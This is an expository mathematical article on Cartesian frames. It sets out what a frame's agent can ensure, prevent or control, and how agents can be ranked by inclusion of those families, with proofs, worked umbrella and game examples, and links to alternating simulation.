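# Ranking the agents of Cartesian frames by what they can ensure, prevent or control

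## What is a Cartesian frame, and what can its agent ensure, prevent or control?

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical model of a choice. It has a set of options for an agent, a set of possible states of the agent's environment (the rest of the world), and a rule that assigns an outcome to each pair of option and state. It can be written as a matrix in which each row is an option, each column is a state of the environment, and each entry is the world that results. Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the model in October 2020 in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of a series of forum posts.

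The theory of Cartesian frames is related to decision theory and game theory, but it doesn't address what those fields mostly study, which is how a sensible agent would choose. A frame records the agent's options as rows, without the preferences or probabilities needed to choose between them. The rows are enough to work out what the agent can guarantee, so a natural next step is to rank agents by their guarantees.

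### The matrix

A Cartesian frame C over a set W of worlds is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options, E is a set of environment states, and · is a function that maps each option a and environment state e to a world a·e in W.

A world can be as detailed or as crude as the modeller likes. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper that presents part of the theory to philosophers, describe a driver who must choose between a seaside road and a highway. The worlds in their example are just numbers for how much she likes the result:

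| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The seaside road has a good view in the sun but makes her late in the rain, while the highway always gets her there on time. The world 5 appears four times here, which the definition allows. The definition also allows W to contain worlds that never appear, and it sets no limit on the size of A or E.

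An element of A is an option, a way the agent could be, and Garrabrant avoids calling it an "action". An option may be a whole policy, such as carrying an umbrella if and only if it rains. An environment state determines everything the agent does not choose, including what any other agents do.

The definition is symmetric in rows and columns, so every frame C has a dual C\* = (E, A, ⋆), with e⋆a = a·e, in which agent and environment swap places. The dual's matrix is the transpose of C's, and transposing twice gives back C.

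A frame is laid out like a two-player game in normal form, but each cell contains a world instead of a pair of payoffs. Adding a payoff function for each side turns the frame into such a game. Game theorists call a game without preferences a "game form". *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (Kroupa and Teheux, 2014) describes its components as players, strategies and an outcome function. A frame with at least one option and one environment state is a two-player game form. Mathematicians know frames as Chu spaces, structures from category theory that generalise matrices and ordered sets. Garrabrant renamed them because he reads them as models of agency, and that reading raises different questions.

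Agents are usually modelled as receiving inputs and emitting outputs. Garrabrant calls this the cybernetic agent model, and his example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent. He objects that such models take as given the boundary between agent and environment, a fixed relation across it, and a fixed way of dividing the world into variables. To model a person speaking in this way, one must first decide whether her output is the movement of her mouth or the words. With a Cartesian frame, one asks instead which facts about the world the agent can force to be true or false, and these may include facts about both her mouth and her words. The basic assumption is that the agent chooses freely among options, and the aim is to recover counterparts of outputs, inputs and even time from the pattern of the frame's entries.

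The assumption has a cost. A physical description in which earlier states fix later ones contains no rows to choose between, so somebody has to decide which part of the world to treat as choosing before there is any frame at all. Garrabrant accepts this, and the name reflects it. A frame is one way among many of carving up the same worlds, and it is Cartesian because, inside any one frame, the agent stands apart from its environment as Descartes's soul stands apart from the body. (The name also nods to the Cartesian product A × E, on which the function · operates.)

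### Some option, every environment state

A set of worlds S ⊆ W stands for a property of the world. "Mammoths exist" is the set of worlds with mammoths in them. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, the slides of a talk he gave that October, defines three families of such sets:

- S belongs to Ensure(C) if and only if ∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E: a·e ∈ S.
- S belongs to Prevent(C) if and only if ∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E: a·e ∉ S.
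- S belongs to Ctrl(C) if and only if it belongs to both of the other families.

S is ensurable if the agent has an option that puts the world in S whatever the environment does. It is preventable if the agent has an option that keeps the world out of S whatever the environment does. It is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable, usually through two different options.

The order of the quantifiers matters. The option comes first, so a single row must work against every column, and the agent can have its guarantee without knowing anything about the column. Reversing the order gives a much weaker condition, which requires only that each environment state have some option that works, perhaps a different one each time. For example, someone who wants to have her umbrella exactly when it rains meets the weaker condition, because she can take it in the rain and leave it in the sun.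 She can't guarantee this if she has to decide before looking outside, because neither option works in both kinds of weather.

Kroupa and Teheux have a formula that puts the same point into arithmetic. Let χ(w) be 1 when the world w is in S and 0 when it is not. For a finite frame with at least one row and one column, S is ensurable exactly when

max over a of (min over e of χ(a·e)) = 1.

The weaker condition swaps the max and the min. The swapped value is never smaller than the original and is sometimes larger, as in the example where the umbrella should match the weather.

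The weaker condition, that every column has at least one entry in S, means that no column lies wholly outside S, so the environment could not prevent S if it took the agent's place, as it does in the dual frame C\*. This always holds when the agent can ensure S. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020), a later post in the series, notes that no set is in both Ensure(C) and Prevent(C\*), because if row a lay wholly inside S and column e wholly outside it, the world a·e would be both inside and outside S. The converse fails, since the agent may be unable to ensure S even when the environment cannot prevent it. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026), a paper on the logic of what groups can enforce, shows this with the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each show a coin and neither can force the coins to match or force them to differ.

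The idea behind Ensure is older than Cartesian frames. Game theorists call a coalition α-effective for a set of outcomes when its members have a joint strategy that keeps the outcome in that set, whatever the other players do. For two players, this is Garrabrant's definition in different terms. Garrabrant and colleagues also quote Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as "a proposition which is within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", in support of free choice among options. But if we treat propositions as sets of worlds, Jeffrey's phrase fits the members of Ensure(C) better than the members of A.

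### Row sets and closure

Write R(a) = {a·e : e ∈ E} for the row set of a, that is, everything that can happen if the agent picks a. The definitions then become statements about sets:

- S is ensurable when R(a) ⊆ S for some a.
- S is preventable when R(a) ∩ S = ∅ for some a.

If R(a) ⊆ S and S ⊆ T, then R(a) ⊆ T, so Ensure(C) is closed under supersets. For example, an agent that can ensure that mammoths exist can also ensure that mammoths or cave bears exist. If R(a) is disjoint from T and S ⊆ T, then R(a) is also disjoint from S, so Prevent(C) is closed under subsets. R(a) is disjoint from S exactly when R(a) ⊆ W∖S, so a set is preventable exactly when its complement is ensurable.

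A set S is controllable when S and W∖S are both ensurable. This condition is symmetric in S and W∖S, so Ctrl(C) is closed under complements. In general, it is not closed under supersets or subsets. But if S ⊆ T ⊆ U and both S and U are controllable, then T is also controllable. It is ensurable because S is, and preventable because U is. Wang proves this convexity for full control, that paper's term for the power to force both a proposition and its negation.

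Row sets generate all three families. Ensure(C) consists of the row sets and all their supersets. Prevent(C) consists of the complements of the row sets and all subsets of those complements. For Ctrl(C) one needs a pair of options a and b, and the controllable sets are those with

R(a) ⊆ S ⊆ W∖R(b)

for some such pair. A set S like that exists only if R(a) and R(b) have no world in common, and when they have none, R(a) itself will serve. So an agent controls something exactly when it has two disjoint row sets.

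Oddly, the driver controls nothing, although her two roads are plainly different. Her row sets are {1, 5, 7} for the seaside road and {5} for the highway, and they share the world 5. The seaside road also adds nothing to what she can ensure, because every set that contains {1, 5, 7} contains {5}. Garrabrant and colleagues then give her a third road, through the countryside, worth 6 in any weather. Its row set {6} is disjoint from both of the others, so she now controls, for instance, whether the outcome is worth exactly 6.

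The introductory post also notes that adding options to a frame or deleting environment states never removes a member from any of the three families and may add some. This is because adding options adds row sets, and deleting environment states can only shrink the existing ones.

### Three umbrella frames

Garrabrant's own running example has an agent, an umbrella and some weather. The worlds are ur, us, nr and ns, where u means umbrella, n means no umbrella, r means rain and s means sun. In the first frame, C₁, the agent chooses blind:

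| C₁ | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

The row sets are {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. Taking supersets, then complements, then the overlap gives:

- Ensure(C₁): {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, us, nr}, {ur, us, ns}, {ur, nr, ns}, {us, nr, ns}, W
- Prevent(C₁): {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur}, {us}, {nr}, {ns}, ∅
- Ctrl(C₁): {ur, us}, {nr, ns}

The agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can't ensure, prevent or control the set {ur, ns}, in which the umbrella matches the weather, even though each column has an entry in that set. The same is true of matching in Matching Pennies, where the other player's choice takes the place of the weather.

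In the second frame the agent sees the weather first. It keeps its two old options and gains two conditional ones, "umbrella if and only if rain" (u↔r) and "umbrella if and only if sun" (u↔s):

| C₂ | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |
| **u↔r** | ur | ns |
| **u↔s** | nr | us |

Kroupa and Teheux describe the general recipe. When one player moves after watching the other, the second player's strategies are all the functions from the first player's moves to possible replies. With two kinds of weather and two replies there are 2² = 4 such functions, and they are the four rows. "See the weather first" thus enters the matrix purely as extra rows; the columns stay as they were, and there is no clock anywhere in the frame. The families are now:

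- Ensure(C₂): {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {us, nr}, {ur, us, nr}, {ur, us, ns}, {ur, nr, ns}, {us, nr, ns}, W
- Prevent(C₂): {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {us, nr}, {ur}, {us}, {nr}, {ns}, ∅
- Ctrl(C₂): {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {us, nr}

Letting the agent see the weather adds exactly two sets to each list, {ur, ns} and {us, nr}. Of the six two-world sets, only {ur, nr} ("it rains") and {us, ns} ("it is sunny") are still missing, because the agent can respond to the weather but can't affect it.

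Garrabrant calls such facts observable and treats them as the frame's version of inputs. S is observable if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has a single option that acts like a₀ in worlds in S and like a₁ in worlds outside S. He proves that no set is both observable and controllable, provided there is at least one environment state. If S is controllable, then in any column some option a₀ has its entry outside S and another option a₁ has its entry inside S. If S were also observable, the agent would have an option that acts like a₀ in S and like a₁ outside S. But that option's entry in the column could not be in S, because it would then equal a₀'s entry, which is outside S. Nor could it be outside S, because it would then equal a₁'s entry, which is inside S.

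The third frame adds a column m in which a meteor strikes the earth before the agent is born. There is one new world, also called m, and it results whichever row the agent "picks":

| C₃ | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | m |
| **n** | nr | ns | m |
| **u↔r** | ur | ns | m |
| **u↔s** | nr | us | m |

Every row set now contains m, so every ensurable set does, and no preventable set can:

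- Ensure(C₃): {ur, us, m}, {nr, ns, m}, {ur, ns, m}, {us, nr, m}, {ur, us, nr, m}, {ur, us, ns, m}, {ur, nr, ns, m}, {us, nr, ns, m}, W
- Prevent(C₃): {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {us, nr}, {ur}, {us}, {nr}, {ns}, ∅
- Ctrl(C₃): no sets at all

The agent controls nothing, because it no longer has two disjoint row sets, but it has lost very little. Its preventable sets are the same nine as in C₂, and its ensurable sets are the nine from C₂ with m added to each. It can no longer ensure that it carries an umbrella, but it can ensure that it carries one unless the meteor strikes, which is the set {ur, us, m}. It can also ensure that it doesn't carry one unless the meteor strikes.

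Wang has names for the four positions an agent can be in with respect to a proposition: full control, the power to force only the proposition, the power to force only its negation, and full inability. Sorting every subset of W under those headings gives these counts for the three frames:

| Frame | Subsets of W | Ensurable only | Preventable only | Controllable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
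| C₁ (blind) | 16 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| C₂ (sees the weather) | 16 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| C₃ (meteor) | 32 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

Going from C₁ to C₂ moves two sets from "neither" to "controllable" and doesn't change which sets the agent can only ensure or only prevent. With the meteor, no sets are controllable.

Garrabrant treats controllable sets as the counterpart of an agent's outputs, but concedes that it is counter-intuitive for an agent to have no outputs merely because it might never have existed. He says that one could use the ensurable sets instead, but he prefers controllable sets for their other properties. He also points out that one can always reason under an assumption. Here, deleting the column m leaves C₂, with its four controllable sets. In a comment under the later post, he mentions that early versions of the theory used only ensurable sets and that controllable sets were added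 much later.

### Frames with no options or no environment states

The definition lets A or E be empty, and then the quantifiers give extreme answers.

If A is empty, the agent has no options, so "some option such that…" is false for every S, and Ensure(C), Prevent(C) and Ctrl(C) are all empty. The agent cannot even ensure W, the property that something happens.

If E is empty and A is not, any condition on every environment state holds trivially. Every row set is empty, so it is both contained in and disjoint from every S. All subsets of W are therefore ensurable, preventable and controllable, even ∅, which contains no outcomes. This odd result follows from the rule that deleting a column may add guarantees, since deleting the last column removes every remaining constraint. If A and E are both empty, the first case applies and the agent ensures nothing.

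Garrabrant writes 0 for the frame with no options and one environment state, and ⊤ for the frame with one option and no environment states. The agent of 0 is the weakest and the agent of ⊤ is the strongest. The two frames are duals, so swapping agent and environment turns one into the other. The game-theoretic literature excludes both by definition. Kroupa and Teheux, like Wang, require every player to have at least one strategy, and two standard conditions on effectivity follow: a coalition can always enforce the set of all outcomes (safety) and can never enforce the empty set (liveness). In a frame, safety fails exactly when there are no options, and liveness fails exactly when there are options but no environment states.

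## How does inclusion between ensurable sets rank agents?

If one agent can ensure everything that another can, it is at least as powerful in at least one clear sense. To make this precise, take two frames over the same set of worlds W, C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). D ranks at least as high as C when

Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D).

D ranks strictly higher if the reverse inclusion fails. Garrabrant uses "at least as strong as" for a stricter relation, in which D's agent can copy C's strategies, and proves that this relation implies the inclusion.

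### Ties and incomparable agents

Inclusion between sets is reflexive and transitive, so the ranking is too. Every frame ranks at least as high as itself, and if D ranks at least as high as C and G at least as high as D, then G ranks at least as high as C. A relation with these two properties is a preorder. Unlike the ordering of numbers by size, a preorder allows different things to tie, and it allows pairs in which neither ranks at least as high as the other.

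Two worlds are enough to show both. Let x be the world in which the coins in Matching Pennies match and y the world in which they differ. Ensure(C) is always closed under supersets, and only six families of subsets of W = {x, y} have that property:

| Ensurable sets | An agent with exactly these |
|---|---|
| ∅, {x}, {y}, W | one that has options but faces no environment states |
| {x}, {y}, W | one that decides whether the coins match |
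| {x}, W | one that can force a match but not a difference |
| {y}, W | one that can force a difference but not a match |
| W | a player in Matching Pennies |
| none | one with no options |

The agent that can force only a match and the agent that can force only a difference are incomparable. For every other pair of lines in the table, the agent on the higher line ranks strictly higher.

Ties occur within a line. A player in Matching Pennies has two options, but she can ensure only that the coins either match or differ. A bystander who watches somebody else decide has one option and can ensure the same, so her frame 1_W, whose single row lists x and y, ties with Matching Pennies.

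Every family of non-empty sets that is closed under supersets is the family of ensurable sets for some frame. Such a frame has a row for each set in the family and enough columns for each row to list its whole set. The family of all subsets belongs to ⊤, the frame with one option and no environment states. So the number of ranks over W is the number of families closed under supersets, called a Dedekind number. It is 6 for two worlds, 20 for three, 168 for four and 7,581 for five.

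*A New Game Equivalence and its Modal Logic* (2017) describes a similar comparison that is standard among logicians, in which games are equivalent if they give the players the same "powers", or abilities to force outcomes. That equivalence covers all the players, whereas a tie in the ensurable ranking concerns only the agent. Matching Pennies and the bystander's frame tie, but they give the environment different powers, since it can decide whether the coins match only in the bystander's frame.

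Ranking agents by what they can prevent gives the same order, because a set is preventable exactly when its complement is ensurable. Suppose Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D) and C's agent can prevent S. Then C's agent can ensure W∖S, so D's agent can too, and therefore D's agent can prevent S. Hence Prevent(C) ⊆ Prevent(D). Swapping "ensure" and "prevent" in this argument proves the converse.

### The row test

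A set of n worlds has 2ⁿ subsets, so comparing the two families member by member soon becomes hopeless. Fortunately, it is enough to compare row sets:

Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D) exactly when every row set of C contains some row set of D.

To prove this, suppose first that the inclusion holds, and let a be any option of C. C's agent can ensure R(a) by picking a, so D's agent can ensure R(a) too, which means D has an option b with R(b) ⊆ R(a). Conversely, suppose every row set of C contains a row set of D, and let S be a set that C's agent can ensure. Then C has an option a with R(a) ⊆ S, and D has an option b with R(b) ⊆ R(a), so R(b) ⊆ S and D's agent can ensure S.

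Containment between row sets runs in the opposite direction to inclusion between families of ensurable sets. The higher-ranked agent has the smaller row sets, because a smaller row set leaves the environment fewer outcomes to choose from.

The driver, for example, ranks equally high with or without her seaside road, because that road adds nothing to what she can ensure. The countryside road raises her rank because it lets her ensure {6}, which she couldn't do before, since neither of her old row sets, {1, 5, 7} and {5}, lies inside {6}.

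For finite matrices the test becomes a short procedure:

1. For each option a of C, mark in a table which worlds belong to R(a).
2. For each a, go through the options of D. Look up the entries of each option b in a's line of the table, and drop b at the first unmarked entry. If every entry of b has a mark, b answers a.
3. If some a has no answer, the inclusion fails, and R(a) is a set that C's agent can ensure and D's agent can't. If every a has an answer, D ranks at least as high as C.

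Suppose C has m rows and k columns, D has p rows and q columns, and W has n worlds. Setting up a blank table takes mn steps, marking it takes mk, and the lookups take at most mpq, one for each entry of D against each row of C. The total is at most

mn + mk + mpq.

For two frames with 100 rows and 100 columns each, over 1,000 worlds, the check takes at most 1.11 million steps, whereas the number of subsets of those worlds has 302 digits. Running the check again with C and D exchanged then shows whether their agents tie, one ranks strictly higher, or they are incomparable.

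If W is finite, one can also discard every row set that contains a smaller one. The remaining row sets determine Ensure(C), and two frames tie exactly when their remaining row sets are the same. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* similarly writes a large family as the closure of a minimal set of generators.

### Ranking the umbrella frames

The test only applies to frames that share a set of worlds, so we use W = {ur, us, nr, ns, m} for all of them. We also add a fourth frame, C₄, in which the agent chooses blind and the meteor may strike.

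| Frame | Row sets | Ensurable sets (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ (blind) | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | 14 |
| C₂ (sees the weather) | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {us, nr} | 18 |
| C₃ (sees the weather, meteor) | {ur, us, m}, {nr, ns, m}, {ur, ns, m}, {us, nr, m} | 9 |
| C₄ (blind, meteor) | {ur, us, m}, {nr, ns, m} | 7 |

C₁ and C₂ have twice as many ensurable sets as they had over four worlds, because the world m never occurs in either frame and adding it to a set doesn't change whether the set is ensurable.

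Seeing the weather raises the agent's rank. Both row sets of C₁ are also row sets of C₂, so C₂ ranks at least as high. C₂ ranks strictly higher because its row set {ur, ns} contains no row set of C₁. By the same argument, with m added to every set, C₃ ranks strictly above C₄.

The meteor lowers the agent's rank. Each row set of C₂ is the matching row set of C₃ without m, so each row set of C₃ contains one of C₂. No row set of C₂ contains one of C₃, because every row set of C₃ contains m. So C₂ ranks strictly above C₃, and C₁ ranks strictly above C₄ for the same reason. Comparing controllable sets would not give the full order, because neither C₃ nor C₄ has any.

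C₁ has 14 ensurable sets and C₃ has 9, but the two are incomparable because neither collection includes the other. The agent of C₁ can ensure {ur, us}, which the agent of C₃ can't, because it can't rule out the meteor. The agent of C₃ can ensure {ur, ns, m}, in which its umbrella matches the weather unless the meteor strikes. The agent of C₁ can't ensure this set, because it has to choose without knowing the weather.

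Exchanging agent and environment in C₁ gives a dual frame whose agent is incomparable with that of C₁. The dual frame's agent picks the weather and its environment picks whether there is an umbrella, so its row sets are {ur, nr} and {us, ns}. Neither contains a row set of C₁, and neither lies inside one. A commenter under Garrabrant's later post tried to list every frame that a simple two-by-two frame is at least as strong as, and mistakenly included its transpose. A reply pointed out that the transpose has ensurable sets that the original lacks.

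### What a higher rank means in payoffs

The ranking contains no preferences, but it has an exact meaning for agents that do have them. Let u be a utility function, which assigns a number to every world. For a finite frame C with at least one row and one column, define the best worst-case payoff as

v(C, u) = max over a of (min over e of u(a·e)).

This is the largest payoff that the agent can guarantee itself. The theorem is that D ranks at least as high as C exactly when

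v(D, u) ≥ v(C, u) for every utility function u on W.

Suppose first that D ranks at least as high as C, and let a be an option of C that achieves v(C, u). By the row test, D has an option b with R(b) ⊆ R(a). The lowest payoff in R(b) is therefore at least the lowest payoff in R(a), so b guarantees at least v(C, u).

For the converse, suppose that D's best worst-case payoff is at least C's for every utility function, and let S be a set that C's agent can ensure. Let u be 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Then v(C, u) = 1, so v(D, u) = 1. By the formula from Kroupa and Teheux, D's agent can ensure S.

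The second half of the proof uses only utility functions with values 0 and 1, so an agent that does at least as well as another on all of these does at least as well on every utility function. The theorem also holds for infinite and empty frames if suprema and infima replace maxima and minima, with the infimum over no columns taken as +∞ and the supremum over no rows as −∞.

For a numerical case, suppose that going without an umbrella in the sun is worth 10, having one in the rain 8, having one in the sun 6, and going without one in the rain 0. The value of the meteor can vary:

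| Frame | Best worst case if m is worth 2 | Best worst case if m is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ (blind) | 6 | 6 |
| C₂ (sees the weather) | 8 | 8 |
| C₃ (sees the weather, meteor) | 2 | 8 |
| C₄ (blind, meteor) | 2 | 6 |

The blind agent of C₁ can guarantee at most 6, by always carrying the umbrella. The agent of C₂ can guarantee 8 by carrying it only in the rain. When the meteor is worth 2, the agents of C₃ and C₄ can guarantee only 2, but when it is worth 10 it doesn't affect the minimum.

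C₂ scores at least as high as every other frame in both columns, and C₄ never scores higher than any other frame. C₁ and C₃ swap order between the columns, as incomparable frames must for some pair of utility functions. The theorem needs every utility function because frames of different rank can tie on a single one. C₂ and C₃ tie in the last column, although C₂ ranks strictly higher.

The numbers in the matrix can serve as the driver's payoffs. The highway guarantees 5 whether or not the seaside road is open, and the countryside road guarantees 6. The tie between having the seaside road and not having it holds for any other payoffs too. Even if she hated outcome 5, the seaside road would not help her in the worst case, because it also leads to 5 on a cloudy day. She might still be glad to have the road on a sunny day, which is one reason to object to judging agents by their worst case.

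### Alternating simulation

Written out entry by entry, the row test requires that

∀a ∈ A ∃b ∈ B ∀f ∈ F ∃e ∈ E: a·e = b⋆f.

For each option of C, D must have an option that lets its environment produce only outcomes that C's environment could produce against the option of C. Computer scientists found the same pattern while studying how to check systems of interacting components.

In *Alternating Refinement Relations*, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998) wanted to compare an implementation of one component with its specification while leaving the other components unconstrained. Traditional comparisons let an implementation pass by restricting its environment, for example by refusing certain inputs, so they modelled the environment explicitly. In their alternating transition systems, every agent picks a set of possible next states, and the system moves to the one state that is in every picked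 set. *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath, 2012) uses a version in which two agents pick actions and a function gives the next state. The choices at any one state then form a matrix with states as entries, which is effectively a Cartesian frame.

Alur and colleagues compare two systems through a game between an antagonist and a protagonist. In terms of frames, with C's matrix at the current state of one system and D's at the current state of the other, a round has four steps:

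1. The antagonist picks an option a of C.
2. The protagonist picks an option b of D.
3. The antagonist picks an environment state f of D.
4. The protagonist picks an environment state e of C, and must make the two new states look alike to an observer.

If the protagonist can't produce a match, the antagonist wins. Otherwise they play another round from the new states, and the protagonist wins if the game goes on forever. When the protagonist has a winning strategy, D's system simulates C's. If there is only one round and "look alike" means "are the same world", the protagonist wins exactly when D passes the row test against C.

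An example from the same paper shows how to compare each agent separately. Two processes each control one variable, x or y, and both variables start out false. On the first move, each process can leave its own variable false or make it true. In a variant that Alur and colleagues consider, the process that used to control only y sets both variables whenever both are false. Here 10 means that x is true and y is false, and so on. The y-process has the row sets {00, 10} and {01, 11} in the original system, and {00}, {10}, {01} and {11} in the variant. Each of its old row sets contains one of the new ones, so its rank rises. The x-process goes from {00, 01} and {10, 11} to the single row set {00, 10, 01, 11}, so its rank falls. Together, the two processes can do the same things in both systems.

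To check the full relation, one starts with all pairs of states that look alike and repeatedly deletes the pairs that fail the one-round test against the pairs still on the list, until nothing changes. Alur and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time. The original algorithm goes through all four quantifiers for each pair of states, which for two matrices takes up to mkpq steps. Chatterjee and colleagues found a faster method that works with the set of states that can follow each action, which is the same as the row set, and takes about mpq + mk steps. For two matrices with 100 rows and 100 columns, that is about a million steps instead of a hundred million.

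Simulation and inclusion of ensurable sets are the same relation over a single round, by the row test, but they differ over several rounds. In *Observational Preorders for Alternating Transition Systems*, Demangeon, Dima and Varacca (2023) define an enforcing preorder, which ranks one system at least as high as a second if the agent can enforce in the first every specification it can enforce in the second. They prove that alternating simulation implies this ranking and that the converse fails.

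Their counterexample uses three outcomes, p, q and r. In the first game, the opponent moves first and either chooses p or lets the agent choose between q and r. In the second game, the agent moves first and picks either {p, q} or {p, r}, and the opponent then chooses the outcome from that pair. The agent can enforce {p, q} and {p, r} in both games, and no smaller sets. But the second game does not simulate the first. The protagonist has to commit to a pair in the second game, say {p, q}, and then decide what the opponent does in the first. If the opponent chooses p, the antagonist can select q from the pair, so the outcomes differ. If the opponent lets the agent choose, the antagonist can have the agent choose r, which is not in the pair. Committing to {p, r} fails in the same way.

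A frame treats the whole game as one round, with complete strategies as its rows and columns. The game in which the opponent moves first becomes a matrix with the rows (p, q) and (p, r). The other game's matrix has the rows (p, p, q, q) and (p, r, p, r), because the opponent has four ways to plan its replies. Both matrices have the row sets {p, q} and {p, r}, so they tie. For games with several moves, the ensurable ranking therefore corresponds to the enforcing preorder, and a move-by-move simulation is stricter.

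Writing out complete strategies can also take a lot of computation. The row test is fast relative to the size of the matrix, but an agent that sees one of 20 kinds of weather before deciding about its umbrella has 2²⁰ rows, more than a million. Alur and colleagues study the same comparison for games that go on indefinitely. They ask whether, for every strategy in one system, the other has a strategy whose possible sequences of observations all occur under the first. This is the row test with strategies as rows and sequences as worlds. They prove that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Alternating simulation is sufficient for the comparison to hold and takes much less computation to check.

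## Does ranking agents by what they control give the same answer?

Garrabrant prefers the family of controllable sets as the counterpart of an agent's outputs, so one could also rank D at least as high as C when Ctrl(C) ⊆ Ctrl(D). This ranking never reverses the order given by ensurable sets, but it is much coarser. It also ranks some agents above others even though the higher-ranked agent can't ensure everything the lower-ranked one can.

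### What carries over

Suppose Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D), and let S be a set that C's agent controls. C's agent can then ensure both S and W∖S. D's agent can therefore ensure both, so it also controls S. Hence Ctrl(C) ⊆ Ctrl(D).

The converse fails even with only two worlds, x and y. The frame 1_{x} has a single row whose only entry is x, so its agent can ensure {x} and {x, y}. Likewise, the agent of 1_{y} can ensure {y} and {x, y}. Neither agent controls any set, because each has only one option and control here requires two. The frames therefore tie when ranked by controllable sets, although they are incomparable when ranked by ensurable sets.

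The ensurable sets determine the controllable ones, since S is controllable exactly when S and W∖S are both ensurable. Garrabrant later describes control with a test frame, 2_S, whose agent decides whether the world is in S and whose environment decides everything else. Over three worlds, with S = {x}, it looks like this:

| 2_{x} | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **in S** | x | x |
| **outside S** | y | z |

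The row sets of 2_S are S and W∖S. By the row test, C ranks at least as high as 2_S in the ensurable ranking exactly when one row set of C lies inside S and another lies inside W∖S. This is the condition for C's agent to control S, so the ensurable ranking already determines which sets each agent controls.

For small sets of worlds, it is possible to count how much is lost in the other direction:

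| Worlds | Ranks by ensurable sets | Ranks by controllable sets | Ensurable ranks at which the agent controls nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 168 | 58 | 81 |

With two or three worlds, the only ranks that merge are those of agents that control nothing, but with four worlds, the ranks of some agents that control something merge too. For example, if the blind agent of C₁ gains one of the two conditional options, "umbrella if and only if rain", it can also ensure that its umbrella matches the weather, the set {ur, ns}, so its ensurable rank rises. But it still controls only whether it has an umbrella, because controlling a set also requires being able to ensure its complement, and none of the agent's options guarantees a mismatch.

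### Disjoint rows

As we saw, an agent controls something exactly when two of its row sets have no world in common. (If there are no environment states, every row set is empty and counts as disjoint from itself.)

The same idea gives a row test for the controllable ranking:

Ctrl(C) ⊆ Ctrl(D) exactly when every row set of C that is disjoint from some row set of C contains a row set of D.

For the proof, first suppose that the inclusion holds and that C has options a and b with R(a) disjoint from R(b). C's agent controls R(a), so D's agent does too. D's agent can therefore ensure R(a), so D has a row set inside R(a). Conversely, suppose C's rows pass the test and C's agent controls S. Then C has a row set inside S and a row set outside S. These are disjoint, so each contains a row set of D, and D's agent controls S.

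This is the row test from the ensurable ranking with some of C's rows left out. If every row set of C is disjoint from some other row set of C, no rows are left out, and the two rankings agree on whether D ranks at least as high as C. C₁ and C₂ both meet this condition. The rankings can disagree only over rows that overlap all the others, such as the added row {ur, ns} in the last example, or the single row of 1_{x}.

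If there is at least one environment state, an agent controls something exactly when some utility function makes the worst payoff from one of its options higher than the best payoff from another. If the row sets R(a) and R(b) are disjoint, a utility of 1 on R(a) and 0 elsewhere satisfies this condition. Conversely, if every payoff in R(a) is higher than every payoff in R(b), the two sets can't overlap.

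To control something, an agent therefore needs a choice that settles some fact the same way in every environment state. Changing the outcome in every state is not enough. The driver's choice between the seaside road and the highway changes the outcome in both rain and sun, but she controls nothing. A player in Matching Pennies also controls nothing, although her choice changes the outcome whichever side of the coin the other player shows.

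### A choice and a promise

The most awkward disagreements between the rankings involve agents with little choice and good guarantees. Garrabrant likens the agent of 1_S to a bystander who has nothing to decide but has been promised a world in S. Suppose that one dinner guest is promised fish, while another may choose between soup and salad. Let x, y and z be the worlds with fish, soup and salad:

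| Guest | Row sets | Can ensure | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised fish | {x} | {x}, {x, y}, {x, z}, W | nothing |
| Chooses soup or salad | {y}, {z} | {y}, {z}, {x, y}, {x, z}, {y, z}, W | {y}, {z}, {x, y}, {x, z} |

The guest with the choice ranks strictly higher by controllable sets. By ensurable sets the two guests are incomparable, since only the guest with the choice can ensure soup and only the other can ensure fish. If fish is worth 10 and the other dishes are worth 1 each, the guest with the choice can guarantee only 1 and the other can guarantee 10, so the guest with more control does worse. If fish is worth 0 instead, that guest does better.

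The second guest can ensure {y, z}, meaning that she doesn't get fish, but she doesn't control it because she has no way to get fish. Like the first guest's promise, her guarantee is a result of circumstance.

Here is every way in which the two rankings can combine:

| By ensurable sets | By controllable sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| tie | tie | a player in Matching Pennies and a bystander |
| one strictly higher | the same one strictly higher | C₂ above C₁ |
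| one strictly higher | tie | C₃ above C₄ |
| incomparable | tie | 1_{x} and 1_{y} |
| incomparable | one strictly higher | the guest with a choice above the guest with a promise |
| incomparable | incomparable | C₁ and its dual |

No line has one agent strictly higher in the first column and strictly lower in the second, because an agent that can ensure everything another agent can ensure can also control everything that agent can control.

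### Why Garrabrant emphasises control

Garrabrant prefers controllable sets because of their properties. The most important of these in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* is the theorem that no set is both controllable and observable. He sees this as a hint of time, because what an agent can observe must in some sense come before what it controls, even though a frame doesn't explicitly represent time.

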